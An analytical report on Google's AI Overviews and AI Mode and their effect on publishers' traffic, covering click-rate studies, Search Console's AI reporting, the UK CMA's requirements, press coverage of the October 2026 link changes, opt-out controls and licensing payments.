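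Google did not publish the figures needed to check its claim. It gave no exact number of clicks, did not say what range counts as "relatively stable", and did not break the data down by country or type of website. It also did not separate searches with an AI Overview from those without, or say how soon a person must return to the results for a click not to count as a "quality" click. Google said it sends billions of clicks to websites every day. If the number were five billion, a 3% fall might well count as relatively stable, but websites would lose 150 million visits a day.

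The experiment tested Google's claim about click quality. In an article about their research, Agarwal and Sen reported no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how often they left immediately. PPC Land adds that people were no more or less likely to press the back button, the measure closest to Google's definition of click quality. If AI Overviews mainly removed careless clicks, the remaining clicks should have been better on average. Click quality may still have risen over the year, as Google says, but probably for another reason, such as better ranking.

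Google's claim also covers an earlier period, roughly the year to August 2025. The 40% fall that Chartbeat reported began in July 2025, so the two hardly overlap. In an October 2026 roundup of the dispute, Abu-Fadel still gave Reid's "relatively stable" as Google's answer.

### How a stable total can hide losses

Even for the same year, Google could be right that total clicks are stable and publishers could be right that theirs have fallen sharply. Suppose Google sends out 1,000 clicks, 100 of them to news sites. If news sites lose 40% of their clicks, they get 60. Clicks to other sites then need to rise only 4.4%, from 900 to 940, to keep the total at 1,000.

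Reddit may be among the sites that gained. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite another team's finding that Reddit communities had more comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. This measures activity rather than clicks from Google, but it fits Reid's account of people moving towards forums.

Figures that combine web search with Google's Discover feed can also hide losses in search traffic. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn't traditional Search* reported that search referrals, including Discover, made up 19% of traffic to 565 US and UK news publishers, little changed since early 2019. According to PPC Land, ordinary web search fell from 51% of referrals to news publishers in 2023 to 27% by the end of 2025, as Discover grew. A publisher with steady total traffic from Google might therefore have lost half its search visits and replaced them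 with visits from Discover, which it has little control over.

More searching could also keep the total up. Agarwal and Sen found no sign that AI Overviews make people search more, but their estimate is imprecise. People with AI Overviews averaged 98 searches in two weeks, and hiding the summaries could plausibly have changed that by anything from 22 fewer to 12 more. The study also could not detect habits that take a year to form. Growth in searches therefore remains a possible reason for Google's stable total, though people in the experiment still clicked more overall without AI Overviews.

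### How many clicks the new links would need

If Google keeps AI Overviews at the top of the page, the links inside them will have to replace the clicks lost on the results below. Pew found that 15 of every 100 visits to a results page without an AI Overview led to a click on a result. With an AI Overview, 8 did, and 1 more led to a click on a cited source. By this simple estimate, links inside the answer would need 7 clicks per 100 visits instead of 1 to bring the total back to 15.

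This estimate assumes that searches with an AI Overview would otherwise have had the same 15% click rate as the rest. Their rate would probably have been lower, since so many are questions with short answers. If it would have been 12%, a fourfold increase would be enough.

It also assumes that every new click adds to the total. Some people who click a link in the answer would otherwise have clicked the same page in the ordinary results further down. If that were true of one new click in four, the links would need 9 clicks per 100 visits, because 2 of the 8 new clicks would only replace clicks on ordinary results.

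The number of searches also has to stay the same. If AI Overviews led people to search 10% more, just under 6 clicks per 100 visits would be enough.

The experiment compared like with like, so it provides a check that does not depend on the first assumption. Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside AI Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. They did not specify whether "all" meant clicks on searches with an AI Overview or clicks on every search, and the difference changes the result considerably. The table shows both versions, calculated from the June click rates with AI Overviews on 41% of searches. All figures are per 100 searches that trigger an AI Overview, except Pew's, which count visits to results pages instead of searches.

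| Source of the rates | Clicks without an AI Overview | Clicks below the answer | Clicks inside the answer | Clicks needed inside | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 15 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 times |
| Agarwal and Sen, if 8% is of clicks on searches with an AI Overview | 62 | 34 | 3 | 28 | About 9 times |
| Agarwal and Sen, if 8% is of clicks on all searches | 62 | 26.7 | 10.3 | 35.3 | About 3.4 times |

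The two studies have very different click rates because Pew recorded only the first thing a person did after each visit to a results page, while Agarwal and Sen counted every click from a search. Some people opened several pages.

AI Overviews accounted for about the same share of clicks in the experiment as in Pew's study, or a slightly smaller one. Sen put the experiment's share at 7 or 8%, and Pew's was one in nine, or 11%. Sen told Seufert that the experiment's share was higher than Pew's, but Pew's 1% figure is a share of visits. The links did not clearly draw a larger share of clicks in early 2026 than in March 2025, despite Google's changes to them in between.

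Google has made many more changes since the experiment ended in February. Agarwal called the effect of more prominent links an open question, referring to the changes from earlier in 2026. The October links would have to do very well to reach even the lowest figure in the table. On Pew's figures, even a 50% increase in clicks on links, which would be a success for most website redesigns, would replace only half a click of the six that websites lose per 100 visits.

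Even if new clicks replaced all the lost ones across the web, some sites would still lose traffic. In the experiment, the top-ranked result lost the most clicks, and new clicks inside the answer would go to the pages Google chose to link there. For example, a consumer guide that ranked first for airline refunds could lose half its visits from those searches, while those visits went to a site that few people had scrolled down to find.

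## What site owners can measure in Search Console

To find out whether the October links brought visitors, site owners have to start with Search Console, a free Google tool. When Google announced the links, Search Console showed how often a site appeared in AI answers but not how often people clicked through. Google began adding click data on 1 December 2026, almost seven weeks later.

### From one total to a separate report

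Less than two years before Google launched a separate AI report, it had no plans for one because it considered AI Overviews part of Search, according to TechWyse's *Google's John Mueller Clarifies How Impressions Are Counted*. In June 2025 Google began counting AI Mode as well, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* reported that site owners would not be able to separate those figures from the rest. Clicks on AI answers and ordinary results went into one web search total. PPC Land's *Google finally gives Search Console its own generative AI visibility reports* described AI traffic as nearly impossible to isolate during that year.

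Google launched the AI performance report on 3 June 2026 for a small group of sites, starting in the UK. *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report* (Schwartz, 2026) says Google opened it to everyone in September. One version covers AI Overviews and AI Mode together, and another covers AI features in Discover. In *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), Google promised impressions by page, country, device and date. These impressions also count towards the site's overall totals.

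Some sites may not see a report. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* reports that, according to Google's John Mueller, it appears only when there is enough data. The report also excludes experiments in Search Labs, Google's programme for trying unfinished features. If Google runs either October test there, the report will not include that test's links.

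### How Google counts an impression

An ordinary result usually gets an impression as soon as the results page loads, even if the searcher never scrolls down to it. According to Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, a link in an AI Overview gets an impression only if the searcher scrolls to it or expands the section that contains it.

The table shows how Google's rules apply to the links in AI answers. Google has not published separate rules for the official-websites section or the related-article links, so these presumably follow the rules of the product they appear in.

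| Link | When it gets an impression | When it gets a click |
|---|---|---|
| Inline link or source card in an AI Overview | The searcher scrolls to it or expands it into view | The searcher opens the outside page |
| Link in AI Mode | The answer appears, unless the searcher has to click to reveal the link | The searcher opens the outside page |
| News carousel card, if Google's general carousel rule applies | The searcher scrolls to that card within the carousel | The searcher opens the article |
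| Underlined words or a follow-up question that starts a new search | Never | Never, though links in the new results count as usual |
| Creator's name that opens a Search profile | Presumably never | Never, because the searcher stays on Google |

The AI Mode row is based on wording that Search Engine Land published in June 2025, which refers to Google's standard rules and does not mention scrolling. A link at the bottom of a long AI Mode answer could therefore get an impression when the same link in an AI Overview would not. Google combines AI Mode and AI Overview impressions in its report.

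Under these rules, a link's click-through rate can fall after the October changes even as the link brings in more visits. Suppose 1,000 people see an AI Overview with a link near the end. If 200 scroll that far and four click, the link has 200 impressions and a click-through rate of 2%. If Google then moves the link to the top, where 900 people see it and nine click, visits more than double but the click-through rate halves to 1%.

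Two links to the same site in one AI answer count as a single impression in the report's main chart, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, so adding a second link wouldn't raise the site's total. But if AI Mode repeats a source after a follow-up question, the trade publication Practical Ecommerce expects that source to get another impression, even though the same person is seeing it again.

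Site owners also cannot check whether Google moved their links higher, because Search Console gives every link in an AI Overview the same position and the AI report has no position figure. According to Search Engine Journal, the details missing from the original report included the passage Google used to support its answer.

### The dispute over clicks

On 15 October, Schwartz argued that Google should release click data if it wanted to show that its new links worked. Google had promised more metrics over time and said it was still working with website owners to understand which insights would help them most. Schwartz answered that owners wanted click data, that Google knew this, and that clicks were the main metric in Google's own advertising business.

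In its reply, Google gave a weak reason for leaving clicks out. The overall Search Console report already included them, so Google plainly knew they were useful. In July, Search Engine Roundtable had suggested that Google left them out because it did not want site owners to compare click-through rates in AI answers with those in ordinary results, but there is no direct evidence for that.

Google had given more detailed reasons to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), but they concerned whether to report AI Overviews and AI Mode separately. Many publishers wanted separate figures because people use the two features differently and each may send a different amount of traffic. Google objected that people move between them in a single search, and that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time. The CMA accepted combined figures in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement*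 (2026).

Without separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, a site owner who sees more AI clicks cannot tell which feature they came from. Google could publish both combined and separate figures, and site owners could average the separate ones over several weeks, so volatility is not a strong reason to withhold them.

The CMA's binding order, *Notice Under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, required Google to provide "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement" with publishers' content in AI features. In its *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA lists impressions, clicks and click-through rate as such metrics, and says it expects Google to report them separately from those for ordinary search results. The CMA published both documents on 3 June, the same day Google launched its report, which did not include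 clicks.

Google had until 3 December to comply, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). A month before the deadline, it still had nothing to announce, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*. It released the click data two days before the deadline. The timing suggests that the deadline influenced Google more than requests from site owners did, although the order covers only AI answers shown to people in the UK and Google released the data worldwide.

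### What the December data adds

Site owners can now see combined clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google is also introducing query groups, which sort searches into topics without listing each one, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026). *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) describes the groups as upcoming.

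Google said it could not show individual searches for privacy reasons, because so many of them are unique. This is reasonable, since a long question about someone's illness or divorce might identify them, but privacy could not have justified withholding a site's total clicks.

Alongside the new data, Google reported that 50% of sites with daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The other half have the same rate or a lower one. The figure also counts every site equally, whether it gets 20 clicks or two million.

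Google also counts impressions differently for ordinary results and links in AI Overviews, so their click-through rates aren't directly comparable. Suppose an ordinary result appears far down the page in 1,000 searches, 300 people scroll to it and 15 click. Google counts all 1,000 searches and records a click-through rate of 1.5%. Under the rule for AI Overviews, it would count only the 300 people who scrolled to the result, and the rate would be 5%. A link in an AI Overview can therefore have a higher recorded rate even if people who see it are less likely to click.

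Early checks by outsiders were less favourable to Google. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reported that, across ten sites, the click-through rate from AI features was less than half the rate from web search. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) compared two periods on a set of publishers' sites. AI impressions rose on every site, but click-through rates in AI features fell on most. He warned that his sites were not representative of the web, and ten sites are too few to contradict Google's 50% figure.

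In Wilson-Beales's data, AI features accounted for a noticeable minority of the typical site's web search clicks. The gap between impressions and clicks was much wider in Discover. He suggested that people may get enough from the AI text there, or that Google may use AI text for stories that would have earned few clicks anyway.

Google also repeated the claim, which its own Nick Fox had made in July, that its AI features send "billions of clicks" to the web every week. *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) pointed out that nobody could check the July claim. That is still true, because each site owner sees only their own site's data. Google counts clicks from Search as a whole in billions per day, so the AI share may be modest. For example, if AI features sent three billion clicks a week and Search as a whole sent three billion a day, AI features would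 account for one click in seven.

### Two explanations for the same totals

Suppose a travel site compares the three weeks before 15 October with the three weeks after. Its AI impressions rise from 10,000 to 15,000, while its total clicks from Google stay at 1,000 (these numbers are invented). Before December, the owner could see only those two figures, which fit two opposite explanations.

| | Before | After, if the new links worked but ordinary clicks fell | After, if the new links did nothing |
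|---|---|---|---|
| AI impressions | 10,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Clicks from AI answers | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Clicks from ordinary results | 900 | 800 | 900 |
| Total clicks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Click-through rate in AI answers | 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The new click data can help distinguish between these explanations if it goes back far enough. Wilson-Beales could compare two periods on the day the data appeared, so Google evidently included some earlier clicks.

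But even if the owner finds that AI clicks doubled to 200, the links may not have brought the site any extra visitors. A hundred people who would have clicked its ordinary result may have clicked the link in the AI answer instead. Or AI Overviews may have started appearing in more of the site's searches and taken away 100 ordinary clicks, which the new links then recovered. The report would look the same in both cases, although without the links the site would have had 1,000 clicks in the first case and only 900 in the second.

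### What a site owner can do

The easiest step is to mark 15 October on every traffic chart, as Digital Matters advises, and compare similar periods before and after it. This will show any sudden change, but the cause may be unclear because of the core update and the new Gemini model in November. For Discover, the owner should compare period totals, because Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)* explains that the chart may omit daily values below a threshold.

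The travel site would do better to compare pages that often appeared in AI answers before 15 October with pages that rarely did. A seasonal drop in travel searches should affect both groups. If clicks fell by 5% in the first group and 15% in the second, the new links could be one reason for the difference.

The groups need to be similar, though. On two sites, Wilson-Beales found that recent articles had a higher click-through rate in AI answers than older ones, but they also did better in ordinary search. An owner who compared new articles with old ones might credit the AI links for an advantage that new articles also have in ordinary search. The work is also slow for large sites. The report's tables are limited to 1,000 rows, and other software cannot yet collect the AI figures automatically, so owners have to export them by hand.

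Site owners can check Google's totals against their server logs, which record requests for the site's pages. Combined with the site's analytics, the logs can also show whether visitors from Google read a second page or bought something. But site owners normally cannot tell from a log whether a visitor came from an AI Overview or an ordinary result, because both arrive from Google. Google argued to the CMA that publishers already had the tools to judge the quality of visits. The CMA disagreed and required Google to identify referrals from AI features. With that information, the travel site could check whether readers who come from AI answers stay longer, at least for visits from the UK.

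Google has not explained whether the AI report counts clicks on Top Stories inside an AI Overview, so a news publisher might mistake clicks on those headlines for clicks on its citations. Wilson-Beales suggests choosing ten stories with high AI click-through rates, searching for their topics while they are live and saving screenshots of the links. The screenshots would show whether the problem could affect the site, but not which link readers clicked.

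One site opted out of Google's AI features to see how many clicks it would lose. In *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, Southern (2026) reports that the site estimated these features had supplied 21% of its clicks, and that clicks on its regular listings may have risen after it opted out. If that rise is real, opting out reduces total clicks by less than the number of AI clicks lost. The test is risky for a site that depends on this traffic, and it measures the value of all AI links together, old and new.

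### Data that would settle the question

A randomised experiment by Google would show whether the changes to source links increase visits to websites across the web. It would have to count every click to an outside website from anywhere on the page, so that people who switched from an ordinary result to a source link were not counted as additional visitors.

Site owners would learn a lot from two additions to Search Console. The first would split a site's ordinary impressions and clicks by whether an AI Overview was on the page. The travel site could then see whether it lost ordinary clicks because more of its searches had AI Overviews, or because fewer people clicked when one appeared. The second would count AI clicks by type of link, which would show whether the extra visits came from inline links or from something else, such as a news carousel.

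## How publishers, search specialists and the press received the changes

When Google announced the new links in October, nobody outside the company could see how often people clicked them. Reporters and search specialists had to judge the changes by Google's description, its earlier updates and what they knew about publishers' falling traffic.

Schwartz, Li and Gangwar published the first articles at noon in New York, within a minute of Google's own post. Search Engine Journal published *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026) at the same time. Google had presumably briefed them beforehand on condition that they wait. This would have given reporters time to question Google, and Schwartz's article already included Google's reply about click data. The secrecy may also help explain why the early coverage has so few reactions from publishers, since it is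 hard to ask them about an announcement that is not yet public.

### How outlets framed the news

Phone and gadget sites treated the changes as product news for search users. Gangwar promised readers in a headline an easier way to find "the websites you're actually looking for", and Li described the changes as the latest step in Google's work on links. In Japan, 石井 presented them as easier access to an answer's source pages.

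The AFP report began with publishers instead. In Deccan Chronicle's version, Google was making links more prominent "as brands and news publishers warn of a sharp decline in their traffic". Geo News' *Google expands visibility of news links in AI-powered search results* (2026) changed this to publishers warning that AI summaries divert readers from their sites, which gives a cause for the decline. Neither version attributes Google's changes to the warnings. AFP also left out the two features Google was testing, the official-websites section and the clickable creator names, which have less to do with news.

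24matins' *Google retouche sa recherche par IA pour remettre les liens en vue* (2026) went further and described Google as correcting course while traffic fell. It said links to the web had become a little less visible on Google's pages and the company was now restoring their visibility. AI Overviews and AI Mode had arrived in France only at the end of July. The 40% fall in Google traffic that 24matins cites covers the year before that, so it can't show how AI answers affected French sites.

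The Ukrainian site InternetUA linked the changes most directly to publishers' complaints about lost traffic. The headline of its article, *Google змінить пошукову видачу з ШІ після скарг видавців* (2026), says Google will change its AI results "after" the complaints. The article's opening paragraph is more cautious and describes the decision as coming amid criticism.

The table shows how early each article brings up publishers' losses.

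| Article | Outlet | Headline, in English where translated | First mention of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangwar | Android Authority, a phone and gadget site | Google is making it easier to find the websites you want | Last sentence |
| Deccan Chronicle | Indian newspaper, with AFP's text | Google boosts news and link visibility | First sentence |
| Geo News | Pakistani broadcaster, with AFP's text | Google expands visibility of news links | First sentence |
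| 24matins | French news site | Google adjusts its AI search to bring links back into view | Line below the headline |
| InternetUA | Ukrainian technology site | Google will change AI results after publishers' complaints | Headline |

Coverage seems to have varied more by type of outlet than by country. 石井's Japanese gadget blog has more in common with Android Authority than with AFP. The headline of Seyfferth's article for a German web magazine mentioned Google's lack of figures, as an American search specialist's might have.

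These outlets are also publishers with an interest in the story. Four of the five in the table ask readers on the article page to choose them as a Preferred Source on Google. The carousels favour chosen sources, so these outlets could gain visits from a feature they were reporting on. That doesn't make their reporting wrong, but the journalists describing publishers' problems work for publishers that have those problems too.

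### Whether the links would bring clicks

Schwartz grew less positive about Google's link updates over ten months. In December 2025 he wrote for Search Engine Land that encouraging clicks from AI answers "is welcome", and hoped it would send websites more traffic. In May 2026 Search Engine Roundtable, the site he runs, said it was "glad" to see Google roll out similar changes. In October he commended Google for trying, but wrote that its attempts to win websites more clicks seemed to "continue to fail".

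He described this as a feeling and gave no click figures, which Google had not yet released. Agarwal and Sen's experiment partly supports him, because links inside AI Overviews did not clearly do better in it than in Pew's earlier data. But the experiment ended in February, so it did not test whether the May or October changes worked any better. The number of updates is weaker evidence of failure, because Google also keeps redesigning features that work well.

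Abu-Fadel (2026) concluded in *Google adds more inline links across AI Search, tests publisher profiles* that the changes give publishers more opportunities for their content or identity to appear in Google's products, but that Google had not shown they would produce more referral traffic. The clickable names in video results, for example, could make a newspaper more visible without bringing many readers to its own site.

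Gangwar thought the new features could be useful to both searchers and creators, but he doubted whether more links and carousels could "offset the substantial loss of traffic" since AI Overviews launched. This is a much harder test than Schwartz's, because clicks on source links could rise a lot and still replace only a small part of the traffic websites had lost.

InternetUA reminded readers that Google was changing the design and position of links and had no plans to give up AI answers, then ended with almost the same question as Gangwar. Better links are at most a partial remedy for publishers who object to the answers themselves.

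### Publishers' own statements

AFP, 24matins and InternetUA describe publishers' complaints, but none quotes a publisher on the new links. The October coverage contains few direct reactions from publishers. The closest is Schwartz's article, in which he wrote "we want click data" on behalf of people who, like him, own websites that depend on readers.

Before October, the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, warned that AI Overviews could be "catastrophic" for publishers' traffic, according to Abu-Fadel. That prediction was about AI Overviews as a whole, not the October changes to source links.

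In June 2026, the independent news site Truthout argued in *Google's New AI-Fueled Search Bar Threatens to Further Upend Journalism Industry* (Owliaei, 2026) that independent journalism needs a lifeline as Google steers readers towards summaries instead of articles. At the end of July, Axios's chief executive wrote in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (VandeHei, 2026) of the "total collapse of Google Search traffic", and said Google had "basically stopped sending people to websites", including Axios, for answers and information. That is a much steeper loss than in Chartbeat's data, where publishers as a group kept 60% of the previous year's referrals from Google Search, though some did far worse than the average.

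The most specific demand came from Apig, which represents French daily newspapers. On 11 August it announced that it had complained about Google to France's competition authority, as 설 (2026) reported in *"AI 검색이 독자 다 뺏어가"⋯프랑스 언론사, 트래픽 급감에 구글 제소*. Apig estimated that traffic to news sites had fallen by 33–38%. It can't have had much French evidence for this, because AI answers had been available in France for only about two weeks, in the middle of the summer holidays. The lower figure matches Chartbeat's for the year to November 2025, and Apig may have relied on data from other countries.

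Apig wanted Google to negotiate over the use of its members' articles in AI answers and to pay for it. Even if a link near the top of the answer brought a French newspaper more readers, Google would still be using the newspaper's work without the agreement Apig wanted.

After the October announcement, the American publisher Ziff Davis said its unpaid referrals from Google had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Southern's article came out on 9 November, so the figure covers at most three and a half weeks of the new links, and probably less. It is evidence that the company was still losing referrals, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the October changes. Ziff Davis also cited its impressions in Search Console's AI report, which do not measure visits.

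Four days after Google's announcement, Guaglione (2026) reported in *The Verge switches up its audience team to prepare for Google Zero* that The Verge, an American technology site, had reorganised its audience team to put loyal readers ahead of traffic and page views. "Google Zero" is the trade's name for a future in which Google sends websites no visitors. The reorganisation shows that at least one publisher was preparing for Google's traffic to disappear, though it was not a reaction to the link changes, since it would have taken longer than four days to plan.

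The Verge has a further stake in the dispute. Abu-Fadel notes that its owner, Penske Media, had sued Google and that a judge dismissed the case. The site has published several pieces about Google and publishers, including an October column by Emma Roth on how AI answers changed their relationship.

Some of the distrust is older than the October changes. Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO* quotes a cofounder of *WTF Is SEO?*, an industry newsletter, who described a growing feeling that Google is "not a partner but a competitor". If many publishers share that feeling, they will probably remain wary of the new links until they see visits from them.

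### Reid on which websites people still want

Elizabeth Reid gave Google's side in a November interview on Patrick McGinnis's show *FOMO Sapiens*. According to Schwartz, she said that people want "AI and the web" but are less interested in some kinds of web content than in others.

She gave a page that only tells people the time zone in Japan as an example of what AI can replace, and fashion blogs as an example of what it can't. She argued that people who used to spend an hour a week reading fashion blogs still want other people's opinions, while most of those who ask a chatbot what to wear never took much interest in fashion. She also mentioned communities, influencers and people who research a subject in depth, but saw less demand for "very shallow surface level reporting".

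Reid's rough test was whether a person would want to read the page or would treat it as "a means to an end". This works well for the time zone and the fashion blog, but less well for a consumer guide to airline refunds. Most travellers read such a guide only to get their money back, so by Reid's test AI can replace it, even if someone spent weeks researching it.

Good work can also lose visits and still be valuable. A newspaper might spend six months finding out that an airline has been refusing valid refund claims. The AI answer would depend on that reporting, but a traveller could learn the main finding from two sentences on Google and never open the article. Wikipedia's articles are not shallow, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that its English edition lost search visits after AI Overviews launched.

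In the published excerpts, Reid gave no figures and described only what Google "generally" sees. Her account is still more useful than that of her colleague Nick Fox, who told the BBC, as reported by Abu-Fadel, that from Google's point of view "the web is thriving". Fox was describing the web as a whole. Reid accepted that people have less use for some of it, so her account is compatible with publishers' reports of losses.

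Another part of the interview fits poorly with Reid's enthusiasm for the web. According to a summary by the search specialist Glenn Gabe, which Schwartz reproduced, she also described suggestions at the end of AI answers that encourage people to continue the conversation. Google's related-article links appear at the end of answers too, so a traveller who finishes reading about refunds may find an article and a follow-up question close together, and only the article leads to another website.

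### Was Google responding to complaints?

InternetUA's headline suggests that publishers' complaints led to the changes. The complaints did come first, but they may not have caused the changes. Publishers had been complaining since AI Overviews launched in 2024, so changes made on almost any later date would have followed a complaint.

The press had also connected earlier link updates with criticism of Google, so by October reporters were familiar with criticism as an explanation, whether or not it was correct. In February 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Links Will Be More Visible In AI Overviews* reported Robby Stein's new pop-ups and link icons as a design change, but Ammon News' *Google's AI search results will make links more obvious*, a repost from The Verge, reported the same update alongside an inquiry into whether Google used publishers' content without "appropriate compensation".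 In May, eWeek's *Google Unveils 5 New AI Search Features* mentioned criticism of Google from publishers and users.

Google has consistently given a different reason for the updates. In August 2024 it described its changes to AI Overviews as part of its work to "connect people to the richness of the web", and its aim in October 2026 was similarly to make exploring the web simpler and more engaging. The long run of updates fits this explanation. In August 2025, a year before Apig complained, Stein had promised more inline links, and the carousels and related-article links that Google improved in October 2026 dated from the spring.

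But the run of updates doesn't rule out pressure on Google either, because the complaints go back just as far. Google acknowledged "some questions about what this means for traffic" in its August 2025 post on click quality. In June 2026, on the day the UK's competition regulator published its order, Google used a post for website owners to present more inline links alongside a switch for opting out of AI answers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*, reasonably took this as an attempt to reassure publishers.

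Google responded to pressure in December when it released click data just before the UK regulator's deadline. The October changes match no comparable demand or deadline. Apig wanted payment and Schwartz wanted click data, and the October changes provided neither. An official-websites section that sends travellers to an airline's refund form does not help newspapers. The news carousels fit publishers' complaints better, but they already existed, and in October Google only extended them to more places.

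The fuller AI Overviews that Google began testing in August also seem likely to reduce visits to websites, because they push the ordinary results "way down lower on the page", as Search Engine Roundtable put it. Google was doing this while promising to move links higher within its AI answers. If its main aim had been to restore publishers' traffic, it would probably have expanded the Overviews more cautiously. The test is also hard to reconcile with making the web easier to explore, unless Google expects people to explore it mainly through AI answers.

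That expectation would explain both changes. Google wants people to use its AI answers, and good links make the answers more useful and easier to check. The answers also depend on websites continuing to publish, so Google has its own reasons to send them some visitors. Complaints probably made this work more urgent and influenced how Google presents it, but there is no good evidence that they prompted the October update in particular. AFP wrote that Google acted "as" publishers issued their warnings, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

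## Opt-outs, payments and legal cases over AI answers

Google still decides whether an article goes into an AI answer and what the publisher gets in return, however prominent the links are. Publishers have therefore asked for a way to leave AI answers without leaving Google Search, and for payment when Google uses their work. Some have taken these demands to regulators or to court. Publishers now have an opt-out, but Google is still testing payments, and an American judge has dismissed three of the publishers' lawsuits.

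### How the opt-out works

On 3 June 2026, Google began testing a switch in Search Console that removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, and stops Google from using the site's pages to ground those answers. The site stays in the ordinary results, though often with an AI answer above it, and Google promised not to use the choice as a ranking signal there.

Owners register their sites with Search Console as "properties", and the switch applies to a whole property. A newspaper might register its full site as one property and its recipes folder as another. According to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, the folder inherits the full site's setting unless the owner changes it separately. The newspaper could therefore keep its journalism out of AI answers and leave its recipes in. It may have to wait for control over single pages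 until 3 March 2027, the deadline set by the UK's competition regulator, the CMA.

Google first gave the switch to some site owners in the UK and planned to extend it worldwide after testing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026) reported that some owners in the United States and other countries had it by 9 July. One of them could see it for only some of his properties.

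### Why blocking Google-Extended does not remove a page

Site owners already had a control called Google-Extended, but it does not opt them out of AI Overviews. They set it in robots.txt, a file of rules for the automated programs that collect web pages. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* describes Google-Extended as a way for websites to manage how Google uses their content to train its Gemini models. The CMA treats it as also covering grounding outside Search, for example in the Gemini chatbot.

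AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Search, so Google writes their answers from pages that its ordinary search crawler has collected. Blocking Google-Extended does not stop that crawler. The block can keep a refund guide out of a Gemini model's training data, but when a traveller asks about a refund, Google can still retrieve the guide and give the model its text, even if the model wasn't trained on the guide.

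Google told the CMA it could extend Google-Extended slightly, by keeping blocked content out of the fine-tuning (additional training) of models used only to write AI answers in Search. It could not remove content those models had already learned from, and it could still ground answers in the blocked pages.

Before June, a publisher that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews could block Google's search crawler, but it would lose its ordinary search traffic too. Its other option was to use Google's preview controls, which apply to AI Overviews but also remove text from the site's ordinary listings.

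| Control | What it limits | Effect on ordinary results | Effect on AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Google's search crawler | Everything Google collects for Search | The site largely disappears | The site largely disappears |
| Preview controls | How much of a page Google may show | Listings have less text, or none | Google can use less of the page, or none |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models, and grounding outside Search | None | Pages can still appear |
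| Switch introduced in June 2026 | Use of the site in Search's AI features | The site stays | The site disappears |

### What a site gives up

A site that opts out loses its links in AI answers and the visits they bring. One site put those visits at 21% of its clicks from Google. Shehata expects news publishers that opt out to also lose their place in the Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews. That loss would matter more if the carousels are becoming more common. Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google’s AI search features means now* quotes Kyle Sutton, head of SEO at *The Washington Post*, who wrote that publishers seemed to be seeing them "a lot more often".

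Opting out also doesn't remove the AI Overview. If the refund guide opts out, Google can write much the same answer from other guides and still show it above the ordinary results. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked more when the extension hid the whole AI Overview, so this isn't evidence that a site gets more clicks by opting out alone.

The outcome might be different if most publishers opted out together, since Google would have less material for its answers. But each publisher does best by staying in while the others opt out, because it then has fewer rivals for the links. Some organisations told the CMA that publishers may feel unable to opt out while AI Overviews are so prominent.

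An opt-out is more useful to a publisher whose information is hard to find elsewhere. If a newspaper spent six months investigating an airline and withheld the investigation from AI answers, Google would have little else to summarise until other sites repeated the findings. The newspaper would probably want to withhold only that investigation, not its routine articles, which is why control over single pages matters.

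### Payment for publishers' work

About 400 publishers take part in Google's News AI licensing pilot, according to a company figure that Abu-Fadel reported on 26 October 2026. They include *The Washington Post*, CNN, Axios and the *Financial Times*. Abu-Fadel does not say how much Google pays, for how long, or which uses of the articles the licences cover.

The Information and Digiday have reported that Google is testing payments for content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The test's terms and participating publishers are also unknown. Abu-Fadel treats it as distinct from the licensing pilot, so the 400 publishers may not earn anything when an AI Overview uses their work.

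Axios joined the pilot even though its chief executive complained in July that Google had basically stopped sending people to websites. A publisher that gets few visits from Google has more reason to accept a licence, so a long list of participants is poor evidence that publishers are content with AI answers.

The pilot covers a small share of the sites that Google's AI answers can draw on. People have selected more than 600,000 sites as Preferred Sources. Even if each of the 400 publishers owned ten of those sites, the pilot would include fewer than 1% of them.

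How Google calculates the payments could matter as much as their size. A fixed annual fee would give a newspaper the same income whether or not anyone clicked. A fee for each click would leave it as dependent on clicks as it is now. A fee for each answer that uses its work sounds fairest, but someone would have to decide which answers used it. When the CMA drafted its attribution rules, it dropped a reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer, partly because identifying them is technically difficult.

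The CMA has not required Google to pay publishers. In its June press release, it argued that the opt-out would strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? wanted the CMA to speed up work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA replied that it would monitor whether publishers could get fair payment and would bring forward further measures "if needed".

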